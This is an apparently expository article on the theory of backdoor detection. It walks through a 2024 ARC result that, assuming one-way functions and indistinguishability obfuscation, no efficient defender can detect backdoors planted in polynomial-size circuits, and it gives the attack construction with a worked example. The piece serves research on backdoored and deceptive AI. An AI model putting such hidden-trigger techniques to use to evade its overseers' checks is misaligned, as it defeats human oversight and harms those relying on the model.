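# Why indistinguishability obfuscation would make backdoor defence impossible for rich function classes

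## Backdoors, obfuscation and the game that defines a defence

A backdoor is a change to a function that alters its output on a secret input, called the trigger, but leaves its output the same on almost all other inputs. The function may be a machine-learning model, such as a classifier that approves or refuses loans, or any other program. Ordinary testing rarely finds backdoors, because a sample of everyday inputs will almost never contain the trigger. Most research on backdoors is experimental, and new attacks and defences keep overtaking one another. A smaller part is theoretical and concerns when a defence can exist at all.

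*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, a 2024 paper from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) by Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, proves a limit on such defences. If the attacker may use any function that a reasonably small logic circuit can compute, no defender with a realistic amount of computing time can recognise the trigger, even with the whole circuit open for inspection. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert, and of indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting programs that conceals which of several equivalent programs one started from. Nobody has proved either assumption outright, so the theorem is conditional. It is also a worst-case result, about the cleverest possible attacker rather than a typical one.

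### A bought classifier and one application

*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) notes that firms commonly outsource model training to cloud providers and trust them to follow the agreed procedure. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the risk with a bank that buys a loan classifier from a supplier called Snoogle. The classifier uses a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount to decide whether to approve a loan. The bank can check its accuracy on a small set of held-out applications. A dishonest Snoogle can easily pass this check, because spot checks on typical applications miss bad behaviour on rare ones. It can then charge customers to learn how to change the last few digits of the requested amount so that the loan is approved.

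*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which a tax office buys a model that selects returns for human audit. The supplier could build in a secret list of favoured people, or make the model pass any fraudulent return on which the filer's address is written a certain way, such as "E 64th St." instead of "East 64th Street". For a language model, the trigger might be a secret password, an example from Hilton's talk on the ARC paper (*Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, 2024).

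Suppose the bank has the classifier's full code, and the classifier approves a particular application. The bank wants to know whether the honest version of the classifier would also have approved it, or whether the supplier planted this answer. It cannot compare the two versions because it has received only one.

### Function classes and circuits

Whether the bank can answer depends heavily on what kinds of function the supplier may deliver. Suppose each function takes a string of n bits as input and outputs a single bit, 0 or 1. A function class is a set of such functions, each with a written description. Christiano and colleagues call this a "representation class" and think of it as a codebook in which every string of R(n) bits names one function. Where computing time matters, they let R(n) grow only polynomially with n. Restricting the output to one bit loses little generality. *Backdoors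 as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, ARC's plain-language companion to the paper, suggests thinking of it as reading a larger model's output one bit at a time.

The indicator functions form a simple class. For each n-bit string a, the indicator 1_a outputs 1 on the input a and 0 on every other input. There are 2ⁿ of them, and describing one takes only the n bits of a. An even smaller class contains just two functions, one that always outputs 0 and one that always outputs 1.

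The class matters because the attacker has to choose both the original function and the backdoored one from it. If the class contains only "always 0" and "always 1", the attacker can change the answer on one input only by switching to the other function, which changes the answer on every input. A richer class contains more functions that are nearly the same as one another, which gives the attacker more ways to hide a backdoor.

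The class in the theorem is very rich. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, each of which computes AND, OR or NOT of the bits that enter it. Here, for instance, is a circuit that outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs a and b is 1:

(a AND NOT b) OR (NOT a AND b)

It has five gates: two NOTs, two ANDs and an OR. A family of circuits, one for each input length n, has polynomial size if some fixed polynomial in n, such as n³, bounds the number of gates. Any computation that finishes in polynomial time can be converted into such a family, so the class includes more or less every computation one could hope to run. ARC notes that Boolean circuits are essentially as expressive as neural networks.

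### Efficient algorithms and what they cannot tell apart

An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the input length and the other stated parameters. For n = 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps takes a million. One that tries every 100-bit input takes 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁰, which would last about forty trillion years at a billion steps a second. This standard distinction is crude, since an algorithm that takes n⁵⁰ steps counts as efficient but is impractical. However, it lets theorists describe the limits of a realistic defender without knowing what computer the defender owns.

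A probability is small enough to ignore if it is negligible, meaning that for every polynomial p, it is below 1/p(n) for all large enough n. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n¹⁰ is not.

With these two notions one can say what it means for two things to look alike to anybody with limited time. Take two random sources, P and Q, each of which produces strings for every n. They are computationally indistinguishable if, for every efficient algorithm A that outputs 0 or 1, the difference

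| Pr[A outputs 1 on a sample from P] − Pr[A outputs 1 on a sample from Q] |

is negligible. In other words, if a coin toss decides whether A sees a sample from P or from Q, then A guesses the source correctly with probability at most one half plus a negligible amount.

Two sources can be very different and still pass this test. Let Q produce 2n truly random bits, and let P use a fixed, public pseudorandom generator to stretch a random n-bit seed to 2n bits. P can produce at most 2ⁿ of the 2²ⁿ possible strings, a vanishing share, so someone with unlimited time could try every seed and check whether any produces the given string. An efficient algorithm has no time for this search, and if one-way functions exist, there are generators for which no other efficient method works either. The theorem about backdoors likewise depends on the limit on the defender's time. With unlimited time, a defender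 could in principle tell the two cases apart, provided the backdoor changes few enough answers.

### Two circuits with one behaviour

The circuit above has an equivalent that looks different:

(a OR b) AND (NOT a OR NOT b)

This circuit also has five gates and outputs 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1. The first circuit joins two separate cases with an OR, while the second requires two conditions to hold together. The text of a circuit therefore contains information about how its author built it, beyond what the circuit does.

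An indistinguishability obfuscator (iO) hides this extra information from efficient readers. It is an efficient randomised algorithm that turns a circuit into another circuit with the same behaviour on every input. If two circuits C₁ and C₂ have equal size and the same behaviour, their obfuscations must be computationally indistinguishable. For example, given an obfuscation of one of the two five-gate circuits, no efficient algorithm can tell which one was obfuscated. The size condition is mild, since one can pad the smaller circuit with idle gates.

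For circuits this small, the obfuscator can easily write out the four-row table of outputs, find the alphabetically first circuit with that table, and print it. Both original circuits then yield the same obfuscated circuit. With a hundred input bits, the table has 2¹⁰⁰ rows, too many to write out. Researchers have long studied whether the same effect can be achieved efficiently.

iO does not keep the function's behaviour secret, because anyone can run the obfuscated circuit. Its definition also guarantees nothing about two circuits that behave differently, even if they differ on only one input out of 2¹⁰⁰. A backdoored function differs from its original on the trigger, so the definition does not by itself guarantee that the backdoor is hidden. Christiano and colleagues therefore also need a puncturable pseudorandom function, which they build from the one-way function.

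### Static and runtime detection

The bank could check whether its classifier contains a backdoor before any customer has applied, which is called static detection. Or it could wait for an application and check whether that application is the trigger, which is called runtime detection.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) frames the static question as a guessing game. A challenger holds a clean classifier and tosses a coin to decide whether to give the examiner that classifier or the version the attack algorithm has made from it. The examiner receives no particular input with the classifier and must say which version it is. The game follows the definition of undetectability that Goldwasser and colleagues set out in 2022. Their paper showed that, for certain training methods and under standard cryptographic assumptions, the examiner cannot do noticeably better than guess.

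This is the main reason why Christiano and colleagues study runtime detection. Static detection was already known to fail in important cases, while runtime detection was still an open question and gives the defender more information. Suppose a classifier has a planted answer on one 256-bit string. An examiner searching for that string from the outside faces 2²⁵⁶ candidates, whereas a runtime defender already has the candidate and only needs to judge it. Goldwasser and colleagues had already described a runtime remedy that averages the classifier's answers over random small changes to the input, but it works only under certain smoothness conditions.

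The paper's second reason concerns who moves last. Runtime detection is enough when the attacker gets one opportunity to tamper with the model. A bank that screens each application, and overrides the classifier when the screen flags one, has in effect modified the model after the supplier did. The bank doesn't need to know whether the classifier was sound, as long as it catches the trigger when it arrives.

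The choice between static and runtime detection also affects how strong an impossibility result is. A defender who can recognise a backdoored circuit statically can also win the runtime game by ignoring the input. So if runtime detection is impossible for some way of planting backdoors, static detection is impossible too, but static detection can be impossible even when runtime detection is possible.

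### The defendability game

Christiano and colleagues turn the bank's question into a game between an attacker and a defender. The game has a fixed function class F on n-bit inputs and two small positive numbers: ε, which limits how much the backdoor may change, and δ, the failure rate the defender will tolerate. The defender's detection strategy is an algorithm that may use randomness, and the attacker knows it in advance. The game then proceeds as follows.

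1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution D over inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker, having seen x*, chooses a backdoored function f* from F.
4. A fair coin decides what the defender receives: either the original function f with a fresh random input x from D, or the backdoored function f* with the trigger x*.
5. The defender answers "accept", meaning that this is the original function on an ordinary input, or "reject", meaning that this is the backdoored function on its trigger.

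A backdoored function has to meet two conditions before it counts, and one that meets both is ε-valid:

Pr[f*(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε for x drawn from D, and f*(x*) ≠ f(x*).

The left-hand condition ensures that f* rarely differs from f. The right-hand condition ensures that there is a backdoor by requiring the two functions to differ on the trigger. f* may also differ from f on other inputs, as long as the total difference stays within ε. If the attacker offers a function that fails either condition, the defender wins that branch of the game regardless of its answer.

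Definition 3.1 of the paper calls the class F ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some detection strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, including those with unlimited computing time. Formally, the strategy must ensure that, for every D and every f, the average over x* of the lowest win probability that any f* can force is at least 1 − δ. A defender can win half the time by tossing a coin, so confidence of one half is worthless.

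The defender has white-box access, so it sees the full description of the function, whereas black-box access would show it only the outputs on chosen inputs. It also learns the input in question, the function's output there, and the values of ε and δ. It can draw as many random inputs from D as it has time for, each labelled by the function it received, whether backdoored or not, and never by a trusted copy of the original. The defender could compute these labels itself from the description, so the samples are useful mainly for showing what ordinary inputs look like.

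The defender sees a description of a function, and one function usually has many descriptions. The attacker chooses the descriptions of f and f* as well as the functions themselves. This matters a great deal for circuits, because the attacker may pick the most confusing circuit available for each function.

The paper also gives a version for real-valued functions, where the average of (f*(x) − f(x))² over D must be at most ε while f* and f differ by at least 1 on the trigger. The theorems use the version with outputs 0 and 1.

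### How small ε has to be

A smaller ε favours the defender in this game, even though a rarer change is harder to find by chance. ε limits which backdoored functions the attacker may choose, so lowering it rules out some that would otherwise have been allowed.

Suppose there are only ten kinds of loan application, and let F contain every possible table of ten yes-or-no answers, 1,024 tables in all. The attacker makes the ten kinds equally likely, picks a random table as f, receives a randomly chosen trigger, and flips that entry to get f*. The two tables disagree on a tenth of the applications, so the backdoor is valid if ε is at least 0.1. No defender can detect it better than by guessing, even with unlimited time. A random table with one entry flipped is still a random table, so the defender sees a random table and a random entry whether or not there is a backdoor.

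If ε is lowered to 0.01, the same flip changes too much to be valid. The attacker can adapt by choosing a D that gives nine of the kinds a probability of 1% each and the tenth 91%. A flip on one of the nine is then valid, but the trigger lands among the nine only 9% of the time. The defender accepts whenever it sees the common kind, guesses otherwise, and wins 95.5% of the games against this attack. As ε shrinks further, the attacker can plant a valid backdoor less often.

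Richer classes need a smaller ε. How small depends on the class's VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which its functions realise every possible pattern of answers. For the tables, it is ten. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited time wins almost surely if and only if ε is small compared with one over the VC dimension. A definition of defence that required success for every ε would therefore rule out all but trivial classes, even for defenders with unlimited time.

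Their Definition 5.1 avoids this by letting whoever claims that a class is defendable choose how small ε must be. A class is efficiently defendable if there is some polynomial p, however fast it grows, such that, for every δ > 0 and every positive ε below 1/p(n, 1/δ), the class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ by a strategy that runs in time polynomial in n and 1/δ. A defender who wants more confidence can require a smaller ε and take longer, within polynomial limits.

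This makes the definition generous to defenders, so failing to meet it is more serious. To show that a class is not efficiently defendable, an attacker must beat the defender however small an inverse polynomial the defender chooses as the bound on ε. The attack on circuits uses ε = 2⁻ⁿ with all inputs equally likely, so f and f* disagree on exactly one input, the fewest possible for a valid backdoor.

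### Why chance draws the trigger, and draws it late

In step 2 of the game, the trigger x* is chosen at random, after f is fixed and before f* is. Real attackers choose their triggers, but the game needs some rule to break the symmetry between f and f*. If f* is a backdoored version of f, then f is equally a backdoored version of f*, because the two agree almost everywhere and disagree on x*. As ARC explains, an attacker with a free choice of trigger could in general take any two functions that agree on most inputs, pick an input on which they disagree, and leave the defender with no better than even odds of telling which one is backdoored.

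Randomness alone would not be enough. The paper shows this with an example, using indicator functions, in which the attacker removes an existing backdoor instead of inserting a new one. In the game as it stands, with every n-bit input equally likely, the attacker commits to some f = 1_a before x* is drawn at random. The trigger x* differs from a except with probability 2⁻ⁿ. When it does differ, f outputs 0 on x*, so the backdoored function must output 1 there, and the only indicator function that does so is 1_x*. The defender can therefore reject if the function outputs 1 on the given input and accept otherwise. An honest function outputs 1 on a random input with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so false alarms are rare. Counting also the case where the trigger equals a, the defender loses with probability at most 2⁻ⁿ.

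Suppose instead that the attacker sees the trigger x* before choosing f. The attacker can then take the original function f to be 1_x*, the indicator of x*, and the backdoored function to be 1_b for a fresh random string b. The original outputs 1 on the trigger and the backdoored function outputs 0, so they disagree there, as a backdoor requires. The only other input on which they disagree is b, so they differ on a fraction 2/2ⁿ of inputs, and the backdoor is valid for any ε at least that large.

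Suppose n = 3, x* = 101 and b = 010. If the coin selects the original, the defender sees the indicator of 101 and a random input, perhaps 110. If it selects the backdoor, the defender sees the indicator of 010 and the input 101. In both cases the defender sees the indicator of one random string and a second, independent random string. If b happens to equal x*, the attacker picks a different indicator as the original. With that small adjustment, what the defender sees has exactly the same probability distribution in both cases, so every detection strategy, fast or slow, wins with probability at most one half.

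The class of indicators has VC dimension 1. For any input, some indicator outputs 1 and another outputs 0, but no indicator outputs 1 on two different inputs, so no pair of inputs can receive all four combinations of outputs. By this usual measure, the class should be about the easiest to defend, and in the real game it is. The defence fails in the altered game only because the order of moves is different. There, the original function is the one with a special answer at x*, and the attacker backdoors it by changing that answer to the ordinary one.

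An attacker who can choose the trigger can also do all of this, by picking x* at random and then using the same strategy. The trigger must therefore be both random and chosen late in the game.

Other parts of the set-up favour the attacker. ARC describes the free choice of D and f as a worst-case assumption, made because one may know little about the original model. The attacker can also tailor f* to the single, randomly drawn trigger. In the bank example, a random customer walks in and Snoogle may then deliver a classifier made for that customer alone, whereas in the original story Snoogle had to sell one classifier that would work for every paying client. This concession makes a defence that works in the game stronger, and makes impossibility somewhat easier to prove. The random trigger has the opposite effect because it handicaps the attacker, who cannot choose it.

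Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) made nearly the reverse choices, with nature supplying the distribution and the correct answers and the attacker choosing the input. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), which compares several such games, also lets the attacker choose particular inputs but holds the distribution fixed. It describes its definition as incomparable with that of Christiano and colleagues, in which the attacker controls D, making defence harder, but does not control x*, making defence easier. A theorem in one setting therefore does not carry over to the other without further argument.

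The game also doesn't specify how a backdoor gets into a function. The attacker chooses f* directly, as a supplier could by writing the model's parameters by hand. Many attacks in practice use data poisoning instead, in which the attacker corrupts some of the training examples and training then installs the backdoor. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) argues that this difference is decisive for one common kind of poisoning, where the model learns the rule for recognising triggers only from the labels on its examples. If training can learn the rule from those labels, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it too. Kaneko's defender tries to reconstruct the rule from examples of triggers, which is a different task from judging one input, and those examples may be hard to obtain. But an attacker limited to this kind of poisoning cannot choose f* directly,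 and the obfuscation argument depends on the attacker being able to do so.

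## Polynomial-size circuits: the proof that efficient defence fails

When the function class is the polynomial-size circuits, an efficient defender can do almost no better than toss a coin. This is Theorem 5.5 of Christiano and colleagues, and it assumes that one-way functions and iO exist. Take any polynomial p and any detection strategy that runs in polynomial time. With ε = 2⁻ⁿ, an attacker can keep the strategy's chance of winning the backdoor game below 1/2 + 1/p(n) for all large enough n. (ARC's companion post calls the result Theorem 5.2, its number in an older version of the paper.)

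The class is therefore far from efficiently defendable. Because 2⁻ⁿ eventually drops below the inverse of any polynomial, requiring a smaller ε doesn't help the defender, whose confidence stays close to 50%.

The defender may trace the gates active on the given input, simplify the circuit, train a copy of it on samples, or run it on thousands of similar inputs. The theorem rules out all of these methods because its proof assumes only that the defender runs in polynomial time.

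### Pseudorandom functions and punctured keys

The attack needs an original function whose answers the defender cannot predict. A truly random function would work, but specifying one means recording a separate coin toss for each of the 2ⁿ inputs, and that list is far too long for a circuit of polynomial size.

A pseudorandom function replaces the list with a short key. C_K(x) is its output bit on the input x when the key is the n-bit string K. Anyone who has K can compute C_K(x) quickly. Someone without K may ask for the outputs on any inputs they like. If K is random, no efficient algorithm can tell from these outputs, with more than a negligible advantage, whether they come from C_K or from a list of coin tosses.

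Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed in 1986 how to build such a function from a pseudorandom generator. Suppose the generator G stretches an n-bit seed to 2n bits. The root of a binary tree holds the seed K. If a node holds the seed s, its left child holds the first half of G(s) and its right child holds the second half. The n bits of the input x give a path from the root to a leaf, with 0 for left and 1 for right, and the output is the first bit of the leaf's seed. The tree has 2ⁿ leaves, but computing one output takes only n uses of G.

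The tree also makes it easy to let someone compute the function at every input except one. Suppose n = 3 and the input to withhold is 101. The path from the root to it runs through the nodes 1, 10 and 101. Instead of the root's seed, the recipient gets the seeds of the nodes that branch off this path, which are 0, 11 and 100. The seed at 0 produces the four leaves that begin with 0, the seed at 11 produces 110 and 111, and 100 is already a leaf, so the recipient can compute seven of the eight outputs.

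The missing seed at 101 is the right half of G(s), where s is the undisclosed seed at node 10. The seed at 100 is the left half of G(s), but knowing one half of a pseudorandom string doesn't help an efficient algorithm predict the other. The three seeds form a punctured key, which for general n consists of n seeds.

*Program Obfuscation II*, a set of lecture notes on this technique, gives the two requirements for a puncturable pseudorandom function. The key punctured at x*, written K{x*}, must give the same output as K on every other input. Someone who has K{x*} and x* must also be unable to distinguish C_K(x*) from a fresh random bit with more than a negligible advantage. Three groups of cryptographers observed in 2013 and 2014 that the tree construction meets both requirements, so one-way functions are enough to build a puncturable pseudorandom function.

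A punctured key does not have to hide which leaf is missing. In the example, anyone who sees that the seeds belong to the nodes 0, 11 and 100 can work out that the missing leaf is 101.

### The attack

The attacker plays the game as follows.

1. It makes all 2ⁿ inputs equally likely, draws a random key K, and submits f = iO(C_K), the obfuscated circuit for the pseudorandom function.
2. Chance draws the trigger x*.
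3. The attacker computes the punctured key K{x*} and the correct output b = C_K(x*). It then writes a circuit that compares its input with x*. If they match, the circuit outputs the bit 1 − b, which the attacker has stored in it as a constant. Otherwise it evaluates the pseudorandom function with the punctured key. The obfuscation of this circuit is f*.

In symbols, the backdoored function is

f* = iO( x ↦ 1 − b if x = x*, and C_{K{x*}}(x) otherwise ).

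It agrees with f on every input except x*, so it is always a valid backdoor at ε = 2⁻ⁿ.

Here is the attack for n = 3, with a key whose eight output bits are 10110010 and with the trigger 101.

| Input | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original function f | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Punctured key alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ? | 1 | 0 |
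| Backdoored function f* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The example shows how the attack works but is far too small to be secure. There are only eight 3-bit keys, so a defender can write out the table for each and check whether the circuit it received matches one. The original function always matches one. If the eight tables resembled random ones, the backdoored function would match one by accident only about 3% of the time. With n = 100, the defender would have to search 2¹⁰⁰ keys, which is possible only with unlimited time.

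In the game the attacker must name one particular f, whereas here it draws the key at random. The result still holds, because if a detection strategy wins 51% of the time on average over all keys, it wins at most 51% of the time against some key. The attacker knows the strategy and can choose that key.

The circuits also have to be the same size before the attacker obfuscates them. With n = 100, the original circuit contains a 100-bit key. The backdoored circuit contains a punctured key made of 100 seeds of 100 bits each, or 10,000 bits, plus the trigger and the gates that compare it with the input. Without padding, the backdoored circuit could be larger than the original, and the defender could detect the backdoor by counting gates. The attacker therefore adds idle gates to the original circuit until the sizes match. It can do this before it knows the trigger, because the size of the backdoored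 circuit need not depend on which input is the trigger.

Christiano and colleagues leave this padding implicit. They describe iO roughly and cite a 2014 paper by Amit Sahai and Brent Waters for the exact definition. Sahai and Waters do pad their programs. In their public-key encryption scheme, for instance, they enlarge the encryption program to the size of a modified version used only in the security proof.

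### The intermediate circuit and the three steps

Since f and f* behave differently at x*, the definition of iO doesn't apply to them directly. The proof gets around this with an intermediate circuit that the attacker never submits. It has the same design as the backdoored circuit, with the comparison and the punctured key, but the bit stored for x* is the correct one:

f̃ = iO( x ↦ b if x = x*, and C_{K{x*}}(x) otherwise ).

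The proof then connects what the defender sees in the honest case to what it sees in the backdoored case:

(f, x) ≈ (f, x*) ≈ (f̃, x*) ≈ (f*, x*).

Here x is a fresh random input and ≈ means "is computationally indistinguishable from". Cryptographers call this a hybrid argument. It is enough to consider pairs of a circuit and an input, because the defender can use the pair to compute everything else it receives.

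The step from (f, x) to (f, x*) changes nothing the defender can detect, because the two pairs have exactly the same distribution. This depends on the rule that the attacker chooses f before the trigger x* is drawn at random, which makes x*, like x, a random input independent of f. In the small example, the defender sees a circuit for 10110010 and a random 3-bit string either way.

**From (f, x*) to (f̃, x*).** The circuits inside f and f̃ have the same size and compute the same function. On inputs other than x*, the punctured key gives the same answers as the full key, and on x* the intermediate circuit outputs the stored bit, which is correct. In the example, both circuits have the truth table 10110010. iO therefore makes f and f̃ indistinguishable. With three-bit inputs, the truth-table obfuscator from the previous section would turn both inner circuits into the same circuit.

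The intermediate circuit contains x*, and the defender also knows x*, so the two obfuscations must look alike even to someone who knows x*. The definition that Christiano and colleagues use allows for this, because the efficient procedure that generates the two circuits may also pass information, the "program state", to whoever tries to tell them apart. In this proof, the program state is x*.

**From (f̃, x*) to (f*, x*).** The circuits inside f̃ and f* are identical except for one stored bit, which is b in one and 1 − b in the other. Neither contains the full key K. In the example, someone with the punctured key knows seven of the eight bits, 10110?10, but puncturing leaves them no efficient way to tell whether the missing bit is 0 or 1.

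Suppose some efficient algorithm A could distinguish (f̃, x*) from (f*, x*). An attacker could then use A against the puncturable pseudorandom function. The attacker is given K{x*}, x* and a bit z, which is either C_K(x*) or a fresh random bit. It builds the circuit that stores z at x* and uses the punctured key elsewhere, obfuscates it, and runs A on the result together with x*. A receives f̃ if z is the correct output, and f̃ or f* with equal probability if z is random, so the attacker has half of A's advantage at telling the correct output from a random bit. The attack doesn't need K, and it is efficient because A and the obfuscator both run in polynomial time. If A's advantage were more than negligible, the attack would break the puncturable pseudorandom function, so no such A exists.

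In the definition of puncturing, the adversary chooses the point before the key is drawn, whereas in the game the attacker draws the key first. The order doesn't matter here because x* is random and independent of K.

It remains to add up the steps. Suppose the defender accepts (f, x) with probability a and accepts (f*, x*) with probability a*. It wins with probability

a/2 + (1 − a*)/2 = 1/2 + (a − a*)/2.

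Let η₁ be the defender's advantage at distinguishing f from f̃ when it knows x*, and let η₂ be the advantage of the procedure above against the puncturable pseudorandom function. Passing from (f, x) to (f, x*) contributes nothing, so a − a* is at most η₁ + 2η₂. The defender therefore wins with probability at most 1/2 + η₁/2 + η₂. Both advantages are negligible, so for any polynomial p, this probability is below 1/2 + 1/p(n) for large enough n. If each advantage were 2⁻⁴⁰, for example, the defender's probability of winning would exceed 1/2 by less than two in a trillion.

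### Where the technique comes from

Cryptographers had used this combination of puncturing and obfuscation in many proofs before Christiano and colleagues applied it to backdoors. One example in *Program Obfuscation II* is the public-key encryption scheme of Sahai and Waters. Its public key is an obfuscated program that contains a secret key K and encrypts any message. To show that the program does not reveal K's secrets, the proof replaces K with a key punctured at one point and stores the correct value for that point, as in the intermediate circuit here.

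Sahai and Waters then move the punctured point to a place the program will almost certainly never reach, so they can delete the stored value. The backdoor proof can't do this, because the trigger is an ordinary input and the defender will certainly run the circuit on it. It has to replace the correct value with the wrong one and show that the defender cannot notice.

The number of steps in a hybrid argument also matters, because the possible advantages add up. The lecture notes discuss an encryption scheme that allows computation on encrypted data, where the proof changes the program on one input at a time. That proof needs exponentially many steps, so the advantage at each step must be exponentially small, which requires stronger assumptions than usual. The backdoor changes the program on only one input and its proof has three steps, so the ordinary forms of iO and one-way functions are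 enough.

### What each ingredient does

Suppose first that the defender can run the circuit but cannot read it. To this defender, C_K looks like a list of coin tosses, and it looks just as random after one entry is flipped, as with the ten-entry loan tables in the previous section. The defender cannot tell that the answer at x* is wrong, so the attacker needs only the pseudorandom function, without puncturing or obfuscation. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) recounts a similar, earlier result by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues on a different kind of backdoor. They showed that one-way functions are enough to plant undetectable backdoors when users have only input and output access.

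A defender who can read the circuit would defeat this simple version of the attack by finding where the backdoored circuit compares its input with x* and checking whether the given input is x*. Obfuscation hides the backdoor from this white-box defender too. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* describes iO as a tool for turning black-box guarantees into white-box ones. But iO doesn't do this automatically for every function. It works here because the proof can use puncturing to remove the one sensitive value from the circuit.

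Obfuscation isn't enough on its own either if the original function is very predictable. Suppose f always outputs 0 and the backdoored function outputs 1 on the trigger. The attacker can hide this backdoor from a static examiner by obfuscating a circuit that outputs 1 when G(x) equals a stored string y and 0 otherwise, where G is again a generator that stretches n bits to 2n. If y is random, then with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ no input matches it. The circuit then always outputs 0, and iO makes it indistinguishable from a padded circuit that always outputs 0. If instead y = G(x*), the circuit outputs 1 on x* and on hardly any other input. An efficient examiner cannot tell a random y from G(x*), so it cannot tell whether the obfuscated circuit has a trigger.

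At runtime, however, this backdoor is easy to catch. The defender runs the circuit on a few random inputs and gets 0 each time, then runs it on x* and gets 1. It can infer from the earlier outputs that the output on x* should also have been 0, so it doesn't need to understand the circuit. The pseudorandom function prevents this inference, because its outputs on other inputs don't help the defender predict its output on x*, however many the defender collects.

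The attacker could do without puncturing. Suppose the attacker stored the wrong bit for x* but used the full key K on all other inputs. This circuit behaves the same as the one with the punctured key. If both have the same size, iO makes their obfuscations indistinguishable, so a defender who fails against one fails against the other. The proof needs puncturing because it has to pass through a circuit from which the correct output at x* is truly missing.

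ARC mentions in a footnote that a private puncturable pseudorandom function might also suffice for the construction, but does not work this out. The punctured key of such a function also hides the punctured point, which would provide some of the hiding that the attack otherwise gets from iO.

This argument depends on the attacker's key K staying secret. As ARC points out, a defender who had K could easily distinguish the two cases by computing C_K on the given input and comparing the result with the circuit's output. In the example, C_K outputs 0 on 101 and the backdoored circuit outputs 1. Obfuscation would not prevent this, because the defender needs only the circuit's output.

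*Program Obfuscation II* shows that, in a certain sense, the attacker could not do better with another method of obfuscation. Suppose a new method rewrites a circuit to hide some fact about it, such as whether it treats one input specially. Applying iO to the rewritten circuit keeps that fact hidden, because iO takes only the rewritten circuit as input. The result is also indistinguishable from iO applied directly to the original circuit, once the original is padded to the same size as the rewritten one. So padded iO already hides whatever the new method hides, as long as the new method enlarges circuits by at most a known polynomial factor.

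### What "rich enough" means

Christiano and colleagues summarise the theorem by saying that classes "rich enough to support obfuscation" are not efficiently defendable. The proof requires the class to contain the obfuscated circuits iO(C_K) of a puncturable pseudorandom function, for all possible keys K. For every key and every possible trigger, the class must also contain the obfuscated circuits that give the wrong answer only at that trigger. The intermediate circuit can lie outside the class because the defender never receives it.

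Polynomial-size circuits meet these conditions. The tree construction uses the generator n times, the comparison with x* takes a number of gates proportional to n, and the obfuscator runs in polynomial time, so its output has at most polynomially many gates. The class in the game needs a fixed size limit, such as n¹⁰ gates, and the theorem applies when that limit is large enough for the obfuscator's output.

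The condition concerns how a class describes its functions as well as which functions it contains. Suppose a class contains all the same functions, but each description lists the inputs with special answers. The attacker can still plant a valid backdoor, but the defender can find it by reading the list. Now suppose a class contains only the obfuscated circuits iO(C_K), and any two of them disagree on many inputs, as random functions would. The attacker then cannot change one answer without changing many others, so there is no valid backdoor to plant.

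Adding functions to a class never makes it easier to defend. A detection strategy that works for the larger class also works for the smaller one, because every move open to an attacker in the smaller class is also open in the larger one. The obfuscated circuits in the proof are a small and unusual part of all polynomial-size circuits, but the impossibility result also applies to any other class that contains them with the same descriptions. If a class is too weak to contain these circuits, this attack is unavailable, but another may work.

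### Does it matter that the original function is pseudorandom?

The theorem might seem to concern only models that nobody would use, since their outputs are pseudorandom bits. A bank, for example, would reject a loan classifier that behaved this way.

The objection is partly right, but the theorem doesn't need the original function to be typical. A class is efficiently defendable only if a single efficient strategy works for every original function in it, so one family of functions that defeats every such strategy is enough to show that the class is not efficiently defendable. Given the two assumptions, no efficient detector can work for all polynomial-size circuits, even if it works well on the circuits that people actually build. An efficient detector may still exist for a narrower class, or under particular conditions on how the model was made, but the class or conditions must exclude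 the attack.

Pseudorandom functions also have legitimate uses. The tax office from the previous section might want to audit some returns at random, as well as those that look suspicious. A keyed pseudorandom function suits this because the office can later check each draw and filers can't predict whom it will select. A supplier who flips the answer for one filer has planted the kind of backdoor the theorem describes. The flipped answer doesn't look wrong, because in a random draw there is no visible reason why a particular filer should or shouldn't be selected.

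The pseudorandom part can also be a small part of a useful model. Suppose a classifier decides 90% of loan applications by a simple rule and uses a pseudorandom bit to settle the other 10%, which are borderline. Suppose also that all applications are equally likely. When the trigger falls under the simple rule, the defender can work out the right answer and compare. When it is a borderline case, the defender can only guess. It wins about 95% of the time:

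0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

This doesn't meet the definition, which requires the defender to be able to reach 99%, or any other level, by making ε small enough. Here, making ε a smaller inverse polynomial doesn't help. The attacker can also choose a distribution that contains only borderline applications, which brings the defender's success rate back to about one half.

The theorem does not imply that every circuit can be given an undetectable backdoor. If the original function always outputs 0, a defender can protect it even though it belongs to the class of polynomial-size circuits. The defender runs the circuit on some random inputs and on the input being checked, and rejects the latter if the circuit outputs 1 on it but 0 on all the random ones. This works no matter how the attacker has obfuscated the circuit. More generally, the attack fails whenever the defender can efficiently work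 out the original function's output at the trigger from its outputs elsewhere.

How much the theorem matters for a given model therefore depends on how predictable the model's answers are and how readable its description is. ARC accepts that ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as an obfuscated puncturable pseudorandom function. But a supplier who writes the circuit by hand doesn't have to rely on training to produce it, and needs only a working obfuscator.

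## Whether obfuscators exist, and for which functions

In 2001 Boaz Barak, Oded Goldreich and colleagues studied the most ambitious kind of obfuscation, which they called virtual black-box obfuscation, in which a program reveals nothing beyond its input-output behaviour. If an efficient algorithm can work something out from the obfuscated code, another efficient algorithm must be able to work it out almost as often by only running the program on inputs of its choice.

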